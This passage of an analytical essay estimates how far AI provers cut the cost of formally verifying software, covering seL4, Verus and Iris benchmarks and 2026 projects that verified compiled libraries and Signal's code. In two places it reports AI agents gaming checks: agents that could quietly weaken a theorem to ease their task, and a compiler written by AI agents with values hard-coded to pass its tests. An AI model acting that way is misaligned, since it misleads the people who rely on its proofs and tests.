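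Yang and colleagues ran some models in a general coding agent, which can read files and run Verus any number of times. They also built a custom agent that chooses among more than 16 specialised procedures and stops after 20 steps or 20 minutes. The table's cost per proved task is calculated from their averages.

| Model and setting | Tasks proved | Minutes per task | Cost per task | Cost per proved task |
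| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini, custom agent | 41% | 12.8 | $0.7 | $1.7 |
| GPT-5, custom agent | 56% | 12.7 | $0.5 | $0.9 |
| Sonnet 4.5, general agent | 81% | 7.2 | $5.6 | $6.9 |
| Opus 4.5, general agent | 94% | 15.3 | $13.7 | $14.5 |
| Opus 4.5, no helper lemmas (460 tasks) | 87% | 30.8 | $52 | $60 |

GPT-5 looks like the bargain, at under a dollar per proved task. But it leaves 44% of the tasks unproved, and a program isn't verified until somebody has proved every goal. If a person can prove a leftover goal at a cost of H, the average cost per goal is

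c + (1 − s)H.

The expected cost per goal is $0.52 + 0.44H for GPT-5 and $13.65 + 0.06H for Opus 4.5, where H is the cost of having an expert prove a goal that the model could not. The two are equal when H is about $35, which buys about half an hour of an expert's time at $140,000 a person-year, the rate implied by the seL4 team's 2014 figures. Opus 4.5 is therefore cheaper overall unless experts can prove the remaining goals in under half an hour each, which seems unlikely for goals that a language model has failed to prove. Trying GPT-5 first and passing its failures to Opus 4.5 might be cheaper still.

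Opus 4.5 had the best result but still failed on 52 tasks, including 37 that no configuration tried by Yang and colleagues could solve. One of the tasks it failed cost more than $500.

The last row of the table matters most for the argument about labour. In 460 of the tasks, the original developers had used helper lemmas, and the normal version of the benchmark includes the statements of those lemmas. Without them, Opus 4.5 succeeded less often and each task cost about four times as much. This increase somewhat overstates the effect of removing the lemmas, because these 460 tasks were harder than average and part of the extra money went to proving the lemmas, many of which are separate tasks in the normal version. But on the hardest project, a controller for managing computer clusters, Opus 4.5 proved only 41% of the tasks without the lemmas, at $96 per task or $234 per proved task.

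Yang and colleagues trace many of the failures in that project to inductive invariants. To prove that a property always holds, the prover often has to find a stronger property that each step of the program preserves. Invariants took 80% of the effort in seL4's first refinement proof. An experiment that gives the model finished invariants and lemma statements may therefore leave out some of the work that took experts the most effort.

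Memorisation seems to explain little of the success. One of the eight projects, an operating system called Atmosphere, was not public when the experiments began. Opus 4.5 still proved 93% of the Atmosphere tasks, close to its overall rate.

### Results on seL4 and Iris

Two 2026 studies tested AI on seL4's theorems using models small enough to run on a team's own computers. In one, He and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters to suggest the next step of a proof. Their system keeps a tree of partial proofs and repeatedly extends the most promising one. When Isabelle rejects a step, the system tries swapping in a similar lemma or a more common command. If the search stalls, it calls Sledgehammer, Isabelle's automatic prover. The system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in an existing seL4 benchmark.

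Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 200,000 proof steps with explanations, so that it could write an entire proof in one pass without consulting Isabelle. It proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems. The best earlier result they cite is GPT-4's 27.06%, on a different set of 340. The 77.6% result also came from a different set of theorems, so comparing it with 51.67% doesn't measure the value of searching with feedback, though the difference is in the same direction as in the Putnam results.

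He and colleagues also had people and the system work together, and report that this reduced expert proof-writing effort by 71.1% on average. Suppose the same reduction applied to a whole project in which proof makes up 80% of the labour, roughly seL4's share without the tools. The remaining labour would be

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.289 ≈ 0.43

of the original, or about 6 person-years instead of 13.7. That is a big saving, but it would leave the verified kernel at about the 6 person-years that its unverified relative Pistachio took. The weak point of this calculation is again that the benchmark's theorems were already stated.

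With a larger model, Aria did better on another project, Iris, a Rocq library for proving things about concurrent programs, in which several threads share memory. A single Iris lemma can take an expert days. Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules, 79.2% of them on the first attempt. It averaged 321 seconds per lemma and took 4.7 hours on the slowest. The whole run used about 380 hours of model time and had no human help after the start. Aria also proved all 217 lemmas in a verification of parts of Rust's standard library. Earlier AI provers for Rocq had proved between 12% and 48% of the statements in easier collections.

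Iris has been public for years, so Kan and colleagues removed the model's access to the internet and to the project's history. The model's proofs differed from the published ones, except in trivial one-line cases. The researchers ran the model on a flat-rate subscription, so their results are more informative about time than about price.

A side experiment shows that a figure per goal can depend heavily on how a proof is divided. An unfinished translation of Iris into Lean splits three of its modules into 72 lemmas, while the Rocq original has 49. Aria needed 97 seconds per lemma in Lean and 149 in Rocq, but the totals were almost the same, at about two hours each. A team could halve its price per goal by cutting every goal in two. Heiser's complaint about proof-to-code ratios also applies to figures per goal, which mean little unless the goals are comparable.

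### What seL4's proofs would cost at AI prices

Xu and colleagues estimated what it would cost to have AI prove everything in seL4. They count about 70,000 proof goals in its verification and about 140,000 distinct goals across the history of its repository, which includes goals that the team later revised. For the price they took $12.6 per problem, the average that Requena and colleagues reported:

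70,000 × $12.6 ≈ $0.9 million

140,000 × $12.6 ≈ $1.8 million.

The seL4 team spent 11 person-years on its two refinement proofs, which comes to $1.5 million at $140,000 per person-year. The usual figure of 20 person-years comes to $2.8 million. The AI cost is therefore between a third of the human cost and slightly more than the full human cost. At these prices, AI does not make proofs drastically cheaper.

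The estimate could be too low or too high. The $12.6 is the cost per problem attempted, across five mathematics benchmarks on which the agent solved between 24% and 98% of problems. If the benchmarks are weighted equally, it solved about 60%, so each solved problem cost about $21, which raises the range to $1.5 to $2.9 million. But He and colleagues count only around 20,000 theorems and lemmas in seL4. If the price per problem should apply to each of those, the total at $12.6 each is only about $250,000.

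At Aria's average speed, proving 70,000 goals would take about 6,200 hours of model time. Fifty agents working in parallel could finish in a little over five days, since one agent can assume a lemma while another proves it. The seL4 team's 11 person-years come to about 22,000 hours of work by people with a rare skill. For many organisations, the scarcity of those people may have been a bigger obstacle than their salaries. But this comparison leaves out the hardest part of the experts' work, because somebody would still have to state the 70,000 goals.

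Xu and colleagues made their estimate to explain why they wanted cheaper agents. A conventional agent edits a proof as a text file. When a step fails, the agent receives a line number, opens the file at that line, and queries the proof assistant for what remains to be proved there. Each request resends the conversation so far, and the user pays for it again. Inserting a line also shifts all the lines below it, so the agent has to find its place again.

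Their own agent, AoA, stores the proof as a tree in which each branch has its own goal. For example, a model might have to prove that inserting a number into a search tree adds that number and loses no others. When the model starts a proof by induction, it immediately gets two goals, one for the simplest tree and one for a tree with two branches, without having to look anything up. The model can also mark a small step as obvious, which sends that step to conventional automatic provers.

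On goals that both agents solved with the same language model, Amazon's agent cost 2.3 to 4.7 times as much as AoA, even after correcting for a discount on repeated text that Amazon's agent had not fully used. AoA was also 1.4 to 2 times faster. On a benchmark of goals from verified programs, AoA proved 89.2% of the goals at $3.9 per success, excluding the money spent on failures.

Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, pushed prices lower by deciding how much effort each goal deserves. In their system, CoCo-Prover, a language model acts as a router. It looks at all the goals that are ready for work and chooses a method for each group:

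- automatic search, which needs no language model
- an agent that writes a proof, with a limit on its retries
- an agent that proposes a helper lemma for several goals to share
- an agent that diagnoses failures, looks for counterexamples, and discards only the work that depended on a mistake.

The router's starting rule is to take the cheapest action among those that seem equally likely to prove everything. A helper lemma may cost more than proving one goal directly and still be the cheapest choice if five goals will use it. In a test on 30 problems, removing the lemma agent raised the total cost by 42% and left three problems unsolved. Replacing the router with a fixed routine raised the cost by 40%.

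Yao and colleagues tested CoCo-Prover on 300 goals from C programs and from programs in Why3, another verification tool. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the cheapest of the three models, proved 285 of them for $116, or $0.41 each. GPT-5.6 Terra proved 268 for $241, and Gemini 3.5 Flash proved 284 for $620, or $2.18 each. These totals cover only the solved goals. The next table applies the various prices to Xu and colleagues' count of goals.

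| Source of the price | Price per goal | 70,000 goals | 140,000 goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requena and colleagues, per problem attempted | $12.6 | $880,000 | $1,760,000 |
| Yang and colleagues, Opus 4.5, per task proved | $14.5 | $1,020,000 | $2,030,000 |
| Xu and colleagues, successes only | $3.9 | $270,000 | $550,000 |
| Yao and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash, successes only | $2.18 | $150,000 | $310,000 |
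| Yao and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash, successes only | $0.41 | $29,000 | $57,000 |

If the last two rows held for seL4, its proofs would cost between 2% and 20% of the $1.5 million bill for human work. They probably would not hold for all of it. CoCo-Prover also attempted 43 larger tasks, each of which spread its goals and shared definitions across a code repository. The best model solved 26 of them. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was cheap on separate goals, solved only 6, and ordinary coding agents solved at most three. The low prices seem real for the goals that make up most of a project, but it is uncertain how many goals are more like these larger tasks.

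### What mathematics adds

The Feit–Thompson theorem says that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning roughly that it is built from simple commutative pieces. Its original proof fills about 255 pages. *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* (2013) reports that Gonthier and colleagues needed six years to formalise it. The theorem is one early part of the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the whole classification. According to its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents directed by its staff did the work in 24 days. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes a similar project, in which dozens of agents under one researcher wrote a complete formal proof of Fermat's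 Last Theorem in 11 days.

These are calendar times, so they don't translate directly into cost. Gonthier's team also had to build much of the library their proof relied on, as the seL4 team had to build tools. Still, a far longer proof took weeks instead of years, which is hard to explain without a very large fall in human labour.

Prices per problem have also fallen. In February 2026, Requena and colleagues' agent solved 54.7% of the Putnam problems, and it cost an average of $12.6 per problem across all benchmarks. In October, the system in *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) solved 598 of the 672 problems, or 89%, at an estimated $1.08 per problem including failures. It runs a similar loop but uses a cheaper model, and uses it more economically. The model makes small edits to a proof instead of rewriting it after every error, which saves money because generating text can cost a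 hundred times as much as rereading text from the previous request.

The last few problems remain expensive. Moalla and colleagues eventually solved all 672 with a stronger model, GPT-5.5, at an estimated $17.86 per problem, a quarter of what an earlier system had cost for the same result. But solving the last 74 problems raised the total from about $730 to $12,000, or roughly $150 for each one. A score of 89% is impressive in a competition, but people verifying a program have to pay for the remaining proofs too, because a program with 89% of its goals proved still lacks the theorem its users wanted.

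Success in mathematics may not carry over fully to software, for several reasons. Proofs of mathematical goals usually draw on a shared library. Lean's has hundreds of thousands of lemmas, while Yang and colleagues put the Verus standard library at hundreds. A software goal often concerns data structures and operations that exist only in that program, so the model has to learn them from pages of specification. Solver-based tools like Verus can also fail without showing which hint was missing. Finally, training data contains less of this kind of work, since seL4 has relatively few theorems and much of the reasoning behind them is implicit in the proof assistant's state.

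The large formalisation projects also had a human-written proof to follow, and the theorem they were proving usually stayed fixed. Somebody verifying a new program has no such proof and has to find the invariants while the program is still changing.

Software is easier in one way. Yao and colleagues observe that most goals in a program are routine, and that a few difficult ones decide whether the whole proof succeeds. Prices fit this pattern. Many separate goals cost under a dollar each, while each success on Yang and colleagues' hardest project cost $234 without lemmas. The average goal is now cheap enough that its cost may soon hardly matter. The total will then depend mostly on the invariants and helper lemmas that the difficult goals need, and on whether AI or an expert has to find them.

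## Whole programs verified by AI in 2026

In October and November 2026, three teams published AI-written proofs about complete compiled programs. The AI had to find the invariants and helper lemmas that most benchmarks supply, so these projects test the second premise, that AI removes most proof labour, better than those benchmarks do. But most of the theorems are weaker than seL4's, which complicates comparison with that project.

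### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

The largest project came from Anthropic and the company Theorem, which announced on October 22 that Claude had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Pre-QED* (2026), a critical follow-up, calls the project OSS-Verify.

It started from *fuzzing*, testing a program by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source software. A library can't run by itself, so somebody first writes a *harness*, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. A harness for an XML parser, for example, might pass the bytes to the parser and then free the memory the parser used.

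Fuzzing shows that the harness doesn't crash on the inputs that the fuzzer happened to try. OSS-Verify turned each harness into a theorem about all inputs up to a certain size:

for every input x shorter than 64 MB, program B, run on x in the model M, exits normally.

Here B is the harness and library compiled together, and M is a mathematical model of the processor and the Linux operating system. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a normal exit excludes crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. Memory-safety errors include writes outside the block of memory set aside for some data, and assertions are checks that the programmer put into the code. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could establish the theorem.

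Nobody had to write a separate specification for each library, because the harnesses already existed and the rest of the statement is the same for every program. The team proved 239 such theorems, and some libraries had more than one harness.

The pipeline compiles each library and its harness into a single executable for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. The executable is *statically linked*, meaning it contains all the library code it needs and loads nothing else when it starts. *Pre-QED* explains that the machine code and the models of the processor and operating system therefore fully determine what the program does, so the proof doesn't have to assume how any outside code behaves.

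In an invented example, a program reads a number n from a file, copies the next n bytes into a 256-byte buffer, and writes a zero after them to mark the end. The program checks that n is at most 256, but if n is exactly 256, the zero lands one byte past the end of the buffer. A fuzzer finds this bug only if it generates a file in which n is exactly 256. A proof can't be completed while the bug remains, because it must show that the zero is always written inside the buffer, which is false for n = 256. If the programmer corrects the limit to 255, the proof succeeds, using the invariant that the number of bytes copied so far never exceeds n.

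In compiled code, n and the copying position are just values in registers or memory. The prover has to work out which is which and show that nothing else overwrites them, which is one reason the proofs are so long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report from a Russian open-source news site, gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The whole project produced about 180 million lines of Rocq.

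### The bugs and the stronger theorems

OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone unnoticed for years.

These bugs matter for cost as well as security. Unlike the benchmarks, OSS-Verify ran on ordinary software, where many of the goals were false at first. The AI had to recognise this, change the program and try again, and it still finished at scale.

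The project also included two proofs of functional correctness, a much stronger property than not crashing. A sorting function that returned 0, 0, 0 for every list would satisfy a no-crash theorem without sorting anything.

In one of these proofs, Claude showed that the Linux kernel's zlib implementation follows RFC 1950, the published standard for that compression format. The other proof, in Verus, shows that a new interpreter for a subset of Python, which the AI wrote in Rust, matches a formal description of how CPython, the standard Python implementation, behaves.

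That formal specification could be wrong, so the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs on both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases. According to OpenNET, the roughly 850 programs on which they differed were known edge cases. Such testing can't prove the specification correct, but it provides supporting evidence with very little human labour.

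### How much labour OSS-Verify replaced

The proofs total 180 million lines, far more than people could have written. They average about 750,000 lines per theorem, more than four times the 165,000 lines that people wrote for seL4. The seL4 team spent 11 person-years on its refinement proofs, or one person-year per 15,000 lines. At that rate, 180 million lines would take 12,000 person-years.

That figure greatly exaggerates the saving, because an AI system has little reason to keep its proofs short. A human expert would reach the same theorem with fewer than 33 lines of proof per machine instruction by proving general lemmas and working from the source code where possible.

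A better approach is to ask how much human work remained. Anthropic credits fifteen people, including experienced verification researchers such as Nickolai Zeldovich and Jason Gross. Suppose, as a deliberately high guess, that all fifteen spent a full year on the project. That would be 15 person-years for 239 theorems, or a little over three weeks per theorem. Much of this work would also have gone into things that every proof shares, such as the machine model and the instructions for the AI. If F is this shared labour, v is the human labour specific to one theorem, and N is the number of theorems, the labour per theorem is

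F/N + v.

The seL4 team spent nine person-years on tools and libraries alone, for essentially one program. OSS-Verify could spread a similar effort over hundreds of programs because it checked the same property in each. This saving comes partly from AI and partly from using a uniform property, so a project that needed a new specification for every program would save less.

The size of the proofs allows only a rough estimate of the machine cost. AI companies charge by the *token*, a word or piece of a word. If a line of proof takes ten tokens and a million generated tokens cost $25, then writing 180 million lines once costs $45,000, or about $190 per theorem. A real project also pays for failed attempts, the model's reasoning and rereading earlier text. If only one generated token in a hundred ended up in a finished proof, the total would be $4.5 million, or about $19,000 per theorem. The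 prices and ratios are assumptions. Even $19,000 per theorem is far less than the $1.5 million that seL4's refinement proofs cost in human labour, though each theorem is weaker than seL4's.

### What a harness leaves out

*Pre-QED* raises the most serious objection to OSS-Verify. A proof about a fuzz harness covers only the way that harness uses the library, so the library can still have bugs that appear in other uses even when the proof is valid.

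The XML parser's harness parses one document and then frees the memory. Another program might parse two documents with the same parser, or stop halfway through one and start again. A bug that appears only in those situations wouldn't make the theorem false. A library with ten functions has up to 100,000 possible sequences of five calls. The library's rules will forbid many of them, but a typical harness exercises very few.

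*Pre-QED* proposes a remedy called a *verification harness*, which models every legal use of the library. A proof about the harness would be close to what a user of the library wants to know. The paper gives a procedure for generating harnesses and provides them for 29 libraries as open challenges. They show how to state the broader theorems, but not what it would cost to prove them. A prover would have to find invariants that hold after any permitted sequence of calls, which is closer to the problem that made seL4 expensive.

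OSS-Verify also leaves out multithreaded programs, programs that load library code dynamically, and hardware faults. Dynamic loading is a large omission in practice. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes the OSS-Verify team's acknowledgement that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically to glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The proofs concern RISC-V executables built with musl, a smaller and simpler C library. They are good evidence about the source code, which both versions share, but they don't cover the executables most people run.

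### Proofs for ordinary x86 programs

The security company Zellic and its partner V12 began a project in mid-September 2026 to prove properties of x86 programs that use glibc, and published their first results on October 30. Leip describes what they believe is the first published machine-checked proof covering a complete run of such a program on Linux.

Moving from RISC-V to x86 adds a lot of work, even for a trivial program. Before a C program's own code starts in the function main, the C library runs setup code. This setup typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions on x86 with glibc as on RISC-V with musl.

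During this stage, glibc calls strcmp, which compares two strings of text. Musl's RISC-V version of strcmp has 14 instructions and 4 branches. The glibc version that Zellic and V12 had to verify has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because it uses special instructions that process many bytes at once. It is faster than musl's version but has many more cases to prove.

The theorem covers every run of the program, from when Linux starts it to when it exits. If a run reaches main, it ends in a specified way. A run may instead crash or get stuck during start-up, but the theorem limits what the program can do before that, such as what output it can write.

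Among other things, the proof assumes that the processor matches the one on the developers' test machine. This matters because glibc picks its version of strcmp to suit the processor, so on a different one the program might execute code that the proof doesn't cover. The model is also limited to single-threaded, statically linked programs, as in OSS-Verify.

Zellic and V12 took about six weeks to reach this stage, using frontier AI models guided by human experts. Much of that time went into a model of x86 and a set of reusable proof methods, so the total is a poor guide to the cost of verifying the next program. Leip expects that the reusable parts will only need to be built once, but the researchers have not yet tested this expectation on a collection like OSS-Verify's 123 libraries.

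These results came soon after specialists had described the scaling problem as unsolved. A *verification condition generator* turns a program and its specification into proof goals. According to the Lean presentation from June 2026, these generators hadn't yet scaled inside proof assistants, and researchers around Adam Chlipala had documented the same difficulty in Rocq. A proof assistant has to keep track of everything the program may have done so far, and this record can grow with every instruction and split at every branch. Andres Erbsen, a verification engineer at Google, had reduced the problem to a minimal challenge so that others could work on it. By October, OSS-Verify had proofs about binaries of 18,000 instructions.

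### Signal's encryption code

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, announced on November 10, targeted deeper properties of a single piece of software, libsignal. This is the main code library of Signal, a messaging app whose protocol keeps messages secret from everyone except the sender and the recipient. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs about the machine code compiled from libsignal for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design used in most phones.

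The protocol has two main parts. In the first, a *handshake* called PQXDH, two people agree on a secret key. The handshake combines conventional cryptography with a method meant to withstand quantum computers. In the second, the Triple Ratchet, their devices keep replacing that key as they exchange messages. One part of a ratchet computes each new key from the old one,

kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ),

where H is a function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. The device then deletes kᵢ. Somebody who steals the current key can't work backwards to earlier ones, so earlier messages stay secret. But the thief could compute every later key. To prevent this, the ratchet regularly mixes in a fresh secret that the thief doesn't have.

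The theorems establish four properties:

- **Handshake secrecy:** an outsider doesn't learn the key that the two people agree on.
- **Authentication:** each person is really communicating with the other and not with an impostor.
- **Forward secrecy:** stealing a key doesn't expose earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after a theft, the conversation becomes secure again once the devices have exchanged fresh secrets.

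These properties depend on assumptions about cryptography, and Chaudhuri and colleagues give two kinds of proof. A *symbolic* proof treats encryption as perfect, so an attacker without the key learns nothing from an encrypted message. A *computational* proof is more realistic, because it allows the attacker to be any program with limited running time. It shows that such a program has only a negligible chance of breaking the protocol unless it can also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers consider infeasible.

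Cryptographers often prove a protocol's security guarantees on paper or in a simplified model, but programmers can still make mistakes when they implement it. Chaudhuri and colleagues report the first proofs that connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Signal's users therefore don't have to switch to new software, whereas the developers of miTLS wrote a new implementation that few people adopted.

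### Who did what in the Signal proof

AlphaProof Code divides the work between people and AI roughly in line with Kleppmann's argument. An AI agent writes the specification in Lean with a person's guidance. Once the specification is approved, a team of other agents searches for the proofs on its own. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel has checked it against the approved specification. This prevents the agents from making their task easier by quietly weakening the theorem, the problem the CertiRocq developer warned about.

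The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, a ratio of 250 to 1. The trusted lines contain the specifications and the description of how AArch64 instructions behave. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), DeepMind's announcement of the same project, gives the proof's length as "over three million lines". The two counts may cover different parts of the work, and the gap is another reason not to use proof length as a measure of labour saved.

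The 26,000 trusted lines are a better guide to the amount of human work. People had to guide the writing of these lines and decide whether to approve them, and there are more than five times as many as in seL4's abstract specification. Some should be reusable, since the description of the processor would be the same for other AArch64 programs. AlphaProof Code seems to have automated nearly all of the proving but left people substantial work on the specification.

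VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) reports that the proofs turned up no new flaws in the code they covered. This is good news for Signal's users, but a specification too weak to detect any flaws would have given the same result. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore also tested their approach on historical bugs. If the prover can still prove the theorem for a version of the program with a known security bug, the specification must be missing something. If the bug makes the proof fail, that is some evidence that the specification is strong enough, at least for bugs of that kind.

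The Signal proof has limits similar to those of OSS-Verify. It covers a harness for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole of libsignal, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). VPNLab lists group chats, the Android and iOS apps, key generation and side-channel attacks among the exclusions. A side-channel attack extracts a secret from a physical trace of the computation, such as how long it takes. The omission of key generation matters because all four properties would be worthless in practice if an attacker could guess the keys.

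### Proofs about source code

Runtime Verification, a formal methods company, has built a pipeline that translates Rust programs, rather than machine code, into Lean. Such pipelines have become more practical because AI provers can now prove many of the resulting goals and because Lean has a large library of existing mathematics.

Verifying source code should require less proof per program than verifying machine code. Rust's compiler already prevents most memory errors, and the prover works with named variables and functions instead of registers and addresses. But the client has to trust the translation into Lean and the compiler that produces the final program. This trade was usually attractive when proof labour was expensive. Cheaper proof makes it easier to choose the longer proof about machine code, as OSS-Verify, Zellic and DeepMind did.

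### Why most of these theorems are narrower than seL4's

The table compares these projects with the original seL4 proof. It uses lines of proof as a proxy for machine cost, although they are a poor substitute for the actual amount billed.

| Project | Property | Human work | Proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| seL4 (2009) | The C program does only what its specification allows | 11 person-years on the refinement proofs | 165,000 lines, written by people |
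| OSS-Verify | 239 harnesses exit normally on inputs under 64 MB | Machine model and method, shared by all proofs | About 180 million lines, written by AI |
| AlphaProof Code | Four security properties of one-to-one messaging | Guiding the specification; 26,000 trusted lines | About 6.5 million lines, written by AI |
| Zellic and V12 | Every run that reaches main ends as specified | Experts guided AI for about six weeks | A research preview with proofs about a few binaries |

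The seL4 theorem is broader than a no-crash theorem. Its specification describes the result of every kernel operation and never allows a crash, so functional correctness implies the absence of crashes. The absence of crashes doesn't imply functional correctness, as the useless sorting function shows. A broad theorem can also support further proofs. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports that the company Proofcraft has proved functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality for the version of seL4 that runs on 64-bit ARM processors. No-crash theorems alone would give no basis for proving integrity or confidentiality.

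The theorems seem to be narrower mainly because specifications are scarce. Most of the 123 libraries in OSS-Verify presumably have no formal statement of what they should do, and writing one for each would have taken a lot of expert time. Proving that a library doesn't crash requires no such statement. Where the team had a more detailed reference, as with the published zlib standard and the behaviour of CPython, the AI did prove functional correctness. So the choice of a weak property for most of the libraries isn't good evidence that AI can prove only weak properties.

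The other likely reason is that seL4's proof is harder in a way that these projects only partly test. Most of the OSS-Verify programs read one input, process it and exit. An operating-system kernel keeps running, and its data must remain consistent after any sequence of requests from any program, which is why the invariants took so much of the seL4 team's effort. The Signal proof comes closer because keys persist from one message to the next, but a messaging session has much less shared data than a kernel. *Pre-QED*'s 29 open challenges would be a more demanding test, because a library that can receive any legal sequence of calls must also keep its data consistent, though on a smaller scale.

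## What it costs to write the specification

The theorems in OSS-Verify were narrow mainly because nobody had written down what most of the libraries should do. These missing specifications matter for the third premise, that once AI writes the proofs, the remaining costs are small or also fall. Of the work people must still pay for, writing the specification looks the hardest to hand over to AI, because it records what people want.

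### If proofs were free

If AI wrote every proof for free, a project would still cost 1 − p of its original total, where p is the proof's share of that total. The seL4 team spent 2.2 person-years on design and code and 11 on the refinement proofs, so p = 11/13.2, or about 0.83. The table uses the earlier formula for proofs that are k times cheaper, (1 − p) + p/k, to compare seL4 with a hypothetical project whose cost is split evenly between specification and proof.

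| | Proofs 10 times cheaper | Proofs 100 times cheaper | Proofs free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| seL4 (p = 0.83) | total 4.0 times cheaper | 5.7 times | 6.0 times |
| Half specification (p = 0.5) | total 1.8 times cheaper | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |

Including the half person-year the team spent on specifications lowers the limit for seL4 from six to about five. In both projects, most of the possible saving comes by the time proofs are ten times cheaper, and making them more than a hundred times cheaper saves little more.

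The competitiveness objection compares verified work with unverified work, though, and not with verified work in 2009. Let D be the cost of ordinary design and coding and S the cost of the specification. With free proofs, verified work costs

(D + S)/D = 1 + S/D

times as much as unverified work. For seL4 that is 1 + 0.5/2.2, a premium of 23%. But AI also writes code. If it made design and coding ten times cheaper and did nothing for specifications, D would fall to 0.22 person-years and the verified kernel would cost 3.3 times as much as its rival. Both products would be far cheaper than before, and the verified one would be less competitive. So S has to fall roughly as fast as D.

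### The dispute over the bottleneck

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has already moved from proving to specifying. They wrote after Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, reported that a couple of short prompts asking Claude to formalise some code had led to 16 bug-fixing changes. They welcome the result but say it doesn't show that the code is correct. Their employer, Runtime Verification, has a stake in the answer because it sells expert help with such questions.

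Their example is a queue shared by several threads, where some threads add items and others remove them. Before anyone can prove the queue correct, somebody has to choose which property to prove, such as that the queue never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that some thread can always make progress. Somebody also has to decide whether the computer can run out of memory and which operations other threads can interrupt. A proof assistant is no help until a person or an AI has made these choices, and if they choose the wrong property, even a valid proof won't show that the queue works as intended.

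Most software has no formal specification. *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls this a key bottleneck, since verification tools have nothing to check without one. *The Specification Spectrum* says that proving a system fully correct reverses the usual order of work, because its developers must first write a flawless and complete account of what it should do.

People may also disagree about what the specification should say. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited a benchmark of 161 small programming problems and found 13 whose English descriptions had a valid reading different from the official one. When they asked Claude for every admissible reading of 105 of the problems, it produced 290 candidates. The problems involve functions of only a few lines each, and a system with thousands of users leaves much more room for dispute. Requirements also change during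 a project, and even seL4's abstract specification went through about 300 changes.

The main evidence on the other side also comes from seL4. The abstract specification took four person-months and the refinement proofs took 11 person-years, or 33 times as much work. At $140,000 a person-year, the specification cost about $47,000, or $5 per line of C. Klein and colleagues report that the verification team developed the abstract specification in the same phase as the first refinement proof. These records don't fit well with Tolmach and Klaus's statement that seL4 took years of expert work on specification before any proof mattered. The specification work reaches two person-years only if it includes the 24 person-months spent on the Haskell prototype. That prototype also served as the kernel's design, and an unverified kernel would need a design too.

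Kleppmann finds writing a specification easier than proving by hand, and de Moura finds it easier than writing the optimized implementation. Both may well be right, but they compare the specification with work that AI is taking over. Once AI writes the code and the proof, the specification can account for most of the cost, even if writing it is easier than either of those tasks was for a human.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, saying that specifying often takes more effort than verifying. This seems to contradict the seL4 records, but the quadratic growth of proof effort may explain the difference. The specification could take most of the effort for a small function but only a small share of it for a kernel.

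Yang, Li and colleagues also report that their experts wrote and cross-checked formal specifications for 164 short functions in "several person-weeks". If that means three to six weeks, each specification took about 45 to 90 minutes, or $50 to $100 at seL4's rate of pay. The nearest comparison for proofs comes from *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, in which Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the specifications and code for 1,007 programming-contest problems. The model proved all 1,325 resulting theorems for $1,792, or $1.78 per problem. So a specification written by hand costs perhaps 30 to 60 times as much as its proof. The contest problems are harder than the 164 functions, so the ratio for comparable functions may be higher.

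On these figures, the specification is the largest remaining cost, but it is still fairly cheap at an hour of expert time per function. That wouldn't deter anyone who used to pay a programmer for several hours of work on the function, though it might deter someone who now gets the function from an AI system in a minute.

Some of this hour would be needed even without verification, because anyone who builds a queue has to decide in what order items leave it. De Moura thinks good engineers already know what they want to build. However, a programmer without a specification can save time by leaving a hard question undecided, at least until a user objects to what the code happens to do. A specification can leave questions open too. The abstract specification of seL4 doesn't fix a scheduling policy, so the team could prove the kernel correct without first agreeing on one. *Intent Formalization*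 recommends being similarly selective, with short specifications where misunderstanding is likely and complete ones only where the need for reliability justifies them.

### Cheap sources of specifications

The cheapest specification to write is one that applies to every program, such as OSS-Verify's requirement that a program exit normally. It costs less because it doesn't have to describe what each program is for.

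Most projects also have tests. A test suite used as a specification fixes the output only for the inputs it lists, so a program that stores those answers in a table would meet it. According to de Moura, the C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote contains values hard-coded to satisfy its tests.

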